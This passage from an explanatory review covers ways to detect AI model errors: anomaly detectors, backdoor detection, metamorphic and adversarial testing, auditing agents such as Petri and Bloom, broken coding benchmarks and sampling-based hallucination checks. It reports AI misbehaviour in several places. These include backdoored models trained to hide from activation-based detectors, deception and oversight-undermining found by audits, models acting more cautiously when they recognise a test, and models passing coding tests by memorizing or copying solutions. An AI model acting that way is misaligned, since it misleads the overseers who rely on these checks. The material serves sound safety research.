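| Is this the answer to the science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying text? | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57), rule not learned |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Three of Llama's low scores don't show a failure of the detectors, since Llama never learned to answer differently as Bob on those tasks and there was nothing to find. It did learn Bob's rules for populations and reviews, and the detectors still did poorly. The science questions were an extreme test because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

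Llama's overall averages include the three tasks it did not learn, which exaggerates its difference from Mistral. On the five tasks that both models learned and that have scores for both, the local outlier factor on raw activations averages 0.93 for Mistral and 0.80 for Llama. Most of the remaining gap comes from the population questions, where Mistral scores 0.99 and Llama scores 0.58.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from the research group behind these experiments, links Llama's weaker results to a smaller distance between its average activations as Alice and as Bob. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

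‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ),

the squared distance between the two means divided by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The measure can explain a result afterwards, but it requires examples of Bob's answers, so an operator waiting for an unknown kind of error cannot use it to predict whether a detector will work.

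Detection improved when the detector could also use the whole unlabelled batch of test cases. The quantum entropy rule finds directions in which the test cases vary much more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. EleutherAI points out that the experiments may favour this approach because Bob has a single faulty method for each task, so a batch contains many anomalies of the same type. The approach would help less if every anomaly were of a new type, and it is no use to an operator who has to stop the first bad output.

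### Choosing a layer

Results also depended on the choice of layers and settings. EleutherAI reports that high accuracy on some tasks required settings that may be difficult to tune. For Mistral on the population questions, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an average AUROC of 0.64 in single layers but 1.00 when scores from all layers were combined. But when Johnston and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features to detect Bob's answers about reviews on Llama, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.32, well below chance, while layer 31 alone reached 0.81. EleutherAI chose the best layer for each detector by its average AUROC across all the datasets, which requires labeled anomalies.

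Changing the feature often made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the sparse-autoencoder count. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60, so attributions seemed to contain some separate information, but simple combinations of the two did not improve detection. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat methods that used only activations.

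### New for a harmless reason

A check of this kind may flag anything the model does in a new way, including things it does well. ARC recognised this in its original proposal. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, and the model later plans a clever defence against a thief. The diamond then stays safe for a new reason, and the check may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

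ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief who fakes the evidence has to fake each reading separately. A check could therefore look for a shared cause of the two readings, but whether this works depends on a theory of explanation that ARC had not yet completed. For some uses, ARC thought it might be enough to flag and examine every new situation, which is practical only if new situations are rare.

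Harder questions changed the activations in the Alice and Bob experiments too. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations at layer 16 for the population questions. The direction of greatest variation separated Bob's answers from Alice's, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones.

The AUROCs do not fall when a detector reacts to difficulty, because they compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. Suppose Alice's easy questions score between 1 and 3, her hard ones between 6 and 8, and Bob's hard ones between 10 and 12. The AUROC is 1. But an operator who has only the easy questions might reasonably set the threshold at 3, and the check would flag every hard question that the model answered as Alice. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

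Detecting Bob also differs from detecting mistakes, because Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the detector flagged Bob's correct answers at least as well as his wrong ones, with average AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.79 respectively. If his rule were right 80% of the time, only 20% of the answers flagged by a perfect detector of Bob would be wrong. The detector would also miss any mistakes the model made as Alice.

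### Planted errors and natural ones

Bob's errors may be unusually easy to detect because researchers planted them, using one rule per task and a simple cue that appeared throughout training. ARC recommended also testing detectors on differences that arise naturally. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because it is portraying someone who does not. Johnston and colleagues likewise caution that their artificial tasks are a poor guide to performance in real uses, where detection could be no better than chance.

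*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a promising method that has also been tested mostly on planted behaviour. The method avoids activations because an attacker can train a model to misbehave while its activations look normal. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and, after each one, measures the loss on trusted examples and on the output under test. The loss is higher when the altered model gives the answer a lower probability. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The method therefore flags an output whose loss has a low average correlation with the losses on trusted examples.

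Keenan and colleagues tested the new method on language models with backdoors, which give a hostile reply whenever the prompt contains a certain trigger. On Gemma 2 2B, its AUROC for a simple trigger after full training was 1.00, against 0.94 for the Mahalanobis distance. The gap was larger when the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer: the new method reached 0.98, the Mahalanobis distance 0.55 and the best activation-based method 0.76. When they trained the model to hide its backdoor from an activation-based detector, the new method still scored 1.00, while the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.66. The new method took about 12 seconds per case on this model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods, so they suggest using it to confirm flags from a faster check.

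It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but earlier detectors had already reached 1.00 there, even with the extra names and harder test questions. Keenan and colleagues tested it on questions no harder than those in training and used a version of the score that compares all the test cases with one another. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on population questions or reviews.

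Their theory of why the method works also gives reason to doubt that it would catch ordinary mistakes. A stealthy backdoor has to leave the model's normal performance intact, so it should rely mainly on directions of change in the weights that barely affect trusted examples. An ordinary mistake doesn't have this constraint. A model that gives the wrong population for one city may be using the same mechanism that gives the right population for others. The losses would then move together, and the check would miss the error.

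## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

Anomaly checks wait for a suspicious case to arrive, whereas adversarial testing goes looking for failures by repeating four steps:

1. Generate an input.
2. Run the model on it.
3. Decide whether the output is a failure.
4. Use the result to choose the next input.

An ordinary test set is a fixed list of questions with known answers, so it needs only the middle two steps. In adversarial testing, a program often generates the input, so nobody has written down the correct output and the tester needs another way to recognise a failure.

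### Deciding what counts as a failure

Metamorphic testing, which Chen introduced in 1998, compares a program's outputs on related inputs, so the tester does not need to know the right output for any of them. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that rates the sentiment of a text, whose rating should not change when a synonym replaces one of the words. In general, a metamorphic relation states that if some relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, another relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs:

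Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

The test reports a failure when the inputs satisfy Rᵢ but the outputs do not satisfy Rₒ.

Suppose a language model has to judge whether a claim follows from a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Given the sentence "A man on a wooden chair is playing the guitar" and the claim "A man is performing", it answers "neither". A program then paraphrases the sentence as "A man sits on a wooden chair and plays guitar", and the model now answers that the claim follows. Since the two sentences mean the same thing, at least one answer is wrong, and the test reports a failure. GPT-4 gave this pair of answers in a similar case. The correct answer there was "neither", because the man might have been playing at home, but the test could not show which answer was wrong.

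Some relations specify how the output should change. If a tester multiplies every figure in a company report by ten, a system that extracts emissions from the report should return a figure ten times as large. Other relations link three or more inputs. If A implies B and B implies C, a model should never conclude that A contradicts C.

A tester can also state a property that every output must have, which takes only one run of the model per input to check. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks the property on each. For the emissions system, the property might be that the figures for individual sites are never negative and add up to the company's total. This check would catch a misread digit in one site's figure, but a system that took every figure from the previous year's column would pass.

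If the model writes code, the tester can run that code against a suite of tests. No simple program can recognise a failure in outputs such as long conversations, so testers often use a second model as a grader, which scores the conversation against a written description of the behaviour they are looking for.

### How well metamorphic tests find wrong answers

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The outputs violated the relation in 18% of tests on average, but the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate, at 14%.

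Many of these violations were false alarms. The researchers read more than 900 of them and judged 62% to be real faults. False alarms most often arose because the program changed the input too much or too little. One program meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a model might reasonably fail to understand. In other cases, the software that compared the outputs did not recognise two answers as equivalent. The researchers checked three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so relations with few violations counted as much as those with thousands. The share of real faults among all violations may therefore differ from 62%.

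The original inputs came from datasets with known answers, so we can check how often a violation occurred when the model's original answer was wrong. Cho and colleagues report that in about 27% of all tests, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the original answer was wrong. The table shows rates calculated from their rounded results.

| Task | Violations when the original answer was wrong | Violations when it was correct |
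|---|---|---|
| Does a claim follow from a sentence? | 21% | 18% |
| Answering questions about a text | 13% | 12% |
| Rating sentiment | 28% | 27% |
| Stating how two named things are related | 34% | 31% |

Violations were almost as common after correct answers as after wrong ones, so in these experiments a violation was nearly useless for deciding whether the original answer was wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest this is partly because a model that gets a question wrong often gets the altered version wrong in a similar way. Many violations after a correct answer were also genuine faults, because the model failed on the altered input. The last row is less reliable than the others because its questions can have several correct answers, and the researchers randomly selected one of the relations that the dataset provided for each input.

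Metamorphic tests are more useful for finding types of input that a model handles badly. Even then, some failures are partly due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Cho and colleagues repeated the 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in half of the runs or fewer. They conclude that this randomness is not a major concern. Still, a tester who sees a test fail once should repeat it before trying to fix anything.

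Fixing the fault is also harder than in ordinary software. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article from the same research group, notes that a failing test of a conventional program leads to a specific place in the code, whereas the cause of a metamorphic violation may be spread across billions of parameters. Developers can add a filter or change the prompt without finding the cause.

### From random inputs to guided search

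Random inputs are easy to generate but rarely reveal uncommon failures. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe DeepMind agents that navigated 3D mazes as well as people did on average. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which the agents were likely to fail, but an adversarial search found such mazes. The agents still failed when the researchers simplified these mazes by removing many of the walls.

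One way to guide a search is to repeatedly change the input to lower the agent's expected reward. Another is to train a second model on earlier runs to predict which situations will cause a failure, and then test those. Kohli and colleagues report that both methods found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or might have missed.

If the tester has access to the model's weights, calculus provides a more direct guide. The gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, so the tester can repeatedly move the input in the direction that makes a failure more likely. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used this method in an early automated testing tool for neural networks. DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*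 (2018) calls this differential testing, and describes it as a substitute for a test oracle. (Operators can also compare models on live outputs, where the question is how often they make the same mistake.)

DeepXplore also tries to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible. For two networks A and B that both recognise a picture x as a car, the search in outline tries to increase

p_A(car | x) − p_B(car | x) + λ·n(x),

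where n(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated, and λ sets how much that neuron counts. It stops when the networks disagree.

Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 networks on five datasets, for tasks such as recognising objects, steering a car and detecting malware. On average, DeepXplore took less than a second on a laptop to find an input that exposed an error. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. Retraining networks on the inputs DeepXplore found improved their accuracy by up to 3%.

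The reason for activating more neurons is that a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same fault. Software testers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, because one random input was enough to run all the code in most of the systems tested, while activating less than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. For a test set T and a network with N neurons,

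coverage = (number of neurons with output above t for some x in T) / N.

DeepXplore's inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random ones. Other researchers then used coverage to guide the search. *RobOT* (2021) describes one such tool, DeepHunter, which makes random changes to existing inputs and uses several coverage measures to decide which to pursue.

Many failures can remain even when coverage is high. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. It mistakes a clown for a car because of his red nose. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red neuron, so the two pictures cover both neurons without exposing the mistake, which occurs only when both are active at once. Covering every combination of neurons is impractical, since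 a network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, in addition to all the larger combinations.

### Models that test other models

Language models can now write the tests themselves. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic released a tool that uses one model to audit another for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. As Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains, a researcher instructs an auditor model by describing a scenario in a few sentences. The auditor plays the user and simulates any software tools that the model being tested tries to use. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third model, the judge, then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities.

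Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. It also found, less expectedly, that models told to act independently sometimes tried to report their organisation to outsiders for harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The models seemed to respond partly to how the story was told, since the documents stated that the water was clean but also urged secrecy.

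The judge can make mistakes too. When the same judge scored conversations twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. One judge, o4-mini, consistently gave concerning conversations lower scores than the other judges did. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards three OpenAI models, including itself, which may reflect shared errors. Anthropic warns that the judge may miss subtle problems and flag harmless behaviour, but gives no recall or false-alarm rate. It recommends that people review a sample of the conversations.

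*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. A model generates many scenarios around one behaviour, and the tool calculates the share of conversations that a judge model scores at 7 or above. The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's scores as a judge and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both models may have had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by looking at these models' mistakes.

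A rank correlation measures whether the judge puts conversations in the right order, not its error rate. If a judge scored every conversation three points too high, the correlation could still be perfect, but a conversation that deserved a 4 would wrongly count as a failure. Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently on very high and very low scores, with few major disagreements. That is reassuring about clear cases, but 40 conversations are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

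They also checked whether Bloom could detect behaviour that they had planted. They instructed a model to behave in one of ten odd ways and compared it with the same model without those instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions in nine cases. In the tenth, it couldn't because the model promoted itself about as often without the instructions.

However, the choice of testing model mattered a great deal. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the planted and normal versions differed by about one point in how cheerful they became over time, compared with about six points when other models conducted them. A developer who tested only with GPT-5 could easily have concluded that the behaviour was absent.

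### What a clean run proves

When a search finds no failures, what the tester can conclude depends on how the search chose its inputs. Suppose the inputs are random and the model fails on a share p of them. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

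p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure. By the same calculation, a grader that made no errors on 40 hand-scored conversations could still have an error rate of about 7%.

The bound assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, and that the test oracle recognises every failure. If the oracle catches only a share R of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(Rn). If it catches a quarter, for example, 300 tests with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below about 4%. Estimating R requires some outputs whose correctness is already known.

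Adversarially chosen tests don't put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. If an auditor model writes 300 scenarios and the target passes them all, either failures are rare or the auditor is bad at finding them. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that appeared robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

An adversarial search can find inputs that make a model fail, but it doesn't show how common those failures are in use. The simple mazes that DeepMind's agents failed on might make up one in a thousand of the mazes an agent encounters, or one in a billion. The tester can estimate the failure rate in use if she knows the probability s(x) that the search picks input x and the probability d(x) that x occurs in use. She counts each failure as d(x)/s(x) instead of 1 and divides the total by the number of tests. If a certain type of maze occurs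 once in 100,000 cases but makes up half of the tests, each failure on it counts as 0.00002. She can't use this method for scenarios written by a language model, because nobody knows either probability.

Testers can also estimate how well a search works by planting flaws for it to find, as Gupta and colleagues did. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes "auditing games", in which one team builds a model with a known flaw and auditors try to discover it. The share of planted flaws they discover measures recall, but natural failures may be harder to find, just as ordinary mistakes may have been harder to detect than Bob's faulty rules in the previous section.

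For some properties, mathematical proof can replace testing. Formal verification calculates limits on what a network can output for a whole range of inputs. For example, a neuron that computes 2a − b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, must produce a value between 1.2 and 1.8. The verifier calculates such limits for every layer in turn. If the lowest possible logit for the right class is still higher than the highest possible logit for any other, no input in the range can change the answer. The method proves only the stated property, and it may fail to prove a true one because the limits are often looser than necessary. Kohli and colleagues also note that it does not easily scale to modern networks.

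### Faulty tests

A search can report many failures that are really faults in the test oracle. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that developers have widely used to compare coding models. The model must fix a bug from a description, and it passes if its code passes both hidden tests for the bug and the project's existing tests.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.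 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. They were therefore not a random sample, since faulty tests are one reason a model would fail. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the set was invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strict the criteria are. Even so, faulty tests matter more as models improve, because faulty problems make up a growing share of those that models still fail.

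Auditing only the problems that a model fails also cannot show how often tests accept bad code. The silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, passed every test. OpenAI later examined SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, and this time also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review assisted by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Reviewers using AI may therefore be less likely to notice weak tests.

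Models can also pass tests without solving the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

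### Models that recognise a test

A test may also mislead because its inputs are unlike real ones. A tester can rule out impossible images, as DeepXplore does by keeping every pixel within its valid range. Simulated conversations are harder to make realistic. In Petri's first version, some messages had dates earlier than the end of the target model's training data, so the model could have worked out that they were not live. The auditor's messages also contained 5.8 times as many questions as real users' messages and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

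Many capable models can recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that a model may act more cautiously in a test than in real use, and so seem safer than it is. Sampling test inputs at random does not prevent this if the model can tell every test input from a real one, because the 3/n bound then applies only to its behaviour in tests.

Anthropic tried to make the conversations more realistic by rewriting the scenarios and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes led to a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most models. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic thinks this is probably because some models missed the opportunities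 for such actions, which were hidden among routine material in the more realistic scenarios.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism by how often a simulated conversation was mistaken for the real one when paired with an actual conversation. This rate would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable. It rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor received system prompts, tool definitions and code from real use. The rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks did not change significantly, which suggests that recognising the test had little effect on cheating in those audits, though most simulated conversations were still distinguishable from real ones.

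Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and a newer version can run the target model inside the software it uses in practice. But Petri 2.0's measure of awareness counts only cases where a model states that it is being tested. When such statements become rarer, models may be recognising fewer tests or recognising them without mentioning it.

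## Sampling one model repeatedly

A language model picks its words partly at random. The resulting variation between answers was a nuisance for the metamorphic tests in the previous section, but an operator can use it to check for disagreement by asking one model the same question several times. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero the model always picks the most probable next word, and at higher settings it picks less probable words more often.

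### Counting matching answers

Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that give the model's most common answer. If n of K samples give that answer, the self-consistency is

C = n / K.

The term "self-consistency" comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which used repeated sampling to improve answers. Wang and colleagues had models write out their reasoning up to 40 times per question and took the most common final answer. One problem asked for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. At temperature zero, the model answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Wang and colleagues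 reasoned that a problem often has several routes to the right answer, whereas faulty solutions are less likely to reach the same wrong answer.

Majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on questions where more samples agreed, so Wang and colleagues suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty. The probabilities the model assigned to whole solutions were less useful because they were similar for right and wrong solutions.

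### Checking longer passages

Counting matches works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but two biographies of the same person will rarely be identical. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, instead checked each sentence of a passage against other passages that the model wrote from the same prompt. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each of N sampled passages supports the sentence. The score for sentence i is

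S(i) = (x₁ + … + x_N) / N,

where x is 0 if the passage supports the sentence, 1 if it does not and 0.5 if the judgment is unclear. A sentence that only 4 of 20 passages support scores 0.8.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, but random scores would have reached 73.0% because that share of the sentences contained an error. A harder test was to find completely made-up sentences in passages that were not entirely made up. Random scores reached 29.7%, GPT-3's own word probabilities 38.9% and SelfCheckGPT 53.2%. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article reached 65.3%.

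The method takes a lot of computation. Checking one passage of about eight sentences against 20 samples requires 20 extra passages and about 160 judgments. A small classifier can make the judgments with less computation, and it scored almost as well on the first test, at 92.5%.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

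1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. In reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are in the same group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread across them.

The simplest version estimates the probability of each meaning by counting. If M is the number of samples and n_c is the number in group c,

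SE = −Σ (n_c / M) ln(n_c / M).

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant Canberra, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each meant a different city. Without grouping by meaning, ten different wordings of "Canberra" would also give 2.30. The standard version weights the answers by the model's word probabilities where these are available, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

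The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method put the two versions of the date in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

In the original experiments, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across five question sets and six open models from 2023, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They said it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. They took the method's success as evidence that confabulations were a main category of error, but confabulations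 may have been unusually common in their tests because they withheld the source texts that came with some questions, partly to induce such errors.

### Wrong answers that repeat

Each sample is drawn from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. More samples give a better estimate of those probabilities but no information about which answer is true. If a model asked for Australia's capital outputs "Sydney" 98% of the time, its answers have the same low entropy as if it output "Canberra" 98% of the time. Repeated sampling can therefore detect randomness in the answer, but not a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability. Voting among the samples also fails when a wrong answer is the most probable one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and one wrong answer has 45%, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

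In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model's answer at temperature zero and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They call other wrong answers inconsistent errors. Which group an error falls into depends on these settings. If the temperature-zero answer is wrong and each sample has a 95% chance of repeating it, all 15 will repeat it 46% of the time. If each sample has an 80% chance, all 15 will repeat it about 4% of the time.

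Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors thus made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

To compare how well checks detect the two kinds, they built test sets with equal numbers of each, alongside correct answers. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ were:

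| Check | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average word probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero, its lowest possible value, when all the samples agree. A self-consistent error can then at best tie with a correct answer, which counts as half a success in the AUROC, and it scores as less suspicious than any correct answer whose samples vary. The other checks also got worse, which is more informative because they do not compare samples.

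The mix of errors therefore determines how well semantic entropy works overall. Given the AUROCs in the table, its overall AUROC would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.54 if four fifths were. An operator who tested it on a small model could greatly overestimate how well it would work on a larger one.

### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues improved detection by using activations from a verifier model, a second model that checks the first one's answer. The verifier reads the question and the answer but does not write an answer of its own. A probe, here a small neural network, predicts from the verifier's activations whether the answer is wrong. The cross-model probe combines its score s_V with the score s_M from a probe on the original model:

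score = (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V.

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing values on held-out examples. On self-consistent errors from four models, adding the verifier raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when the sets differed. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The method requires only one pass through the verifier, whereas semantic entropy requires about ten extra answers. However, someone has to label answers as right or wrong to train the probes.

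Some of the gain may come from using a stronger model. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier for Qwen2.5-7B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the 7B model's activations. But a smaller Llama model also helped. Its probe alone had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B's. Together they reached 0.85, so each seems to have contained information the other lacked.

The idea came from the observation that models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is encouraging for checks that use a second model, but it comes from a single pair of models. The Llama model is five times as large and may make fewer errors overall, which would lower the overlap. The figure also excludes cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer in most samples but not all.

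### How often strong agreement is wrong

An operator also needs to know how often an answer is wrong when most samples agree on it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students collected for a course. Each student used two versions of a model or prompt on an assigned set of questions, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The models were OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

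The rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. It was weakest for gpt-4.1 on GPQA. In 77% of gpt-4.1's results on GPQA, at least 80% of the samples agreed. Keeping only those results reduced the error rate of the majority answer only slightly, from 52% to 48%.

The next table treats agreement below 80% as a flag. The last two columns are calculated from Ding's rounded figures for GPQA.

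| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Recall of the flag | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 54% | 24% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 61% | 27% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 29% | 17% |

Flagging answers at random would make recall equal to the false-alarm rate, and the results for gpt-4.1 come closest to that. gpt-4.1 was no more accurate than mini on these questions, but it gave the same answer more often when sampled repeatedly. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

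Many of the errors also recurred across students. On 28% of GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, where "confidently wrong" means that at least 80% of samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. However, only two or three students on average tried each question under the same conditions, and a few of the official answers may be wrong.

Ding then ran a smaller, exploratory check on three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. At least 80% of the samples from Opus 4.7, the largest, agreed on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, 20% of such answers were wrong. On 46 of these questions Ding also compared the models' wrong answers with gpt-4.1's:

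| Claude model | Questions both it and gpt-4.1 got wrong | Same wrong answer | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess over chance was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. These shares look very different from Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, partly because they count only questions that both models got wrong, and partly because two models choosing among three wrong options will often match by chance. (How often models make the same mistake matters most when an operator compares their answers.)

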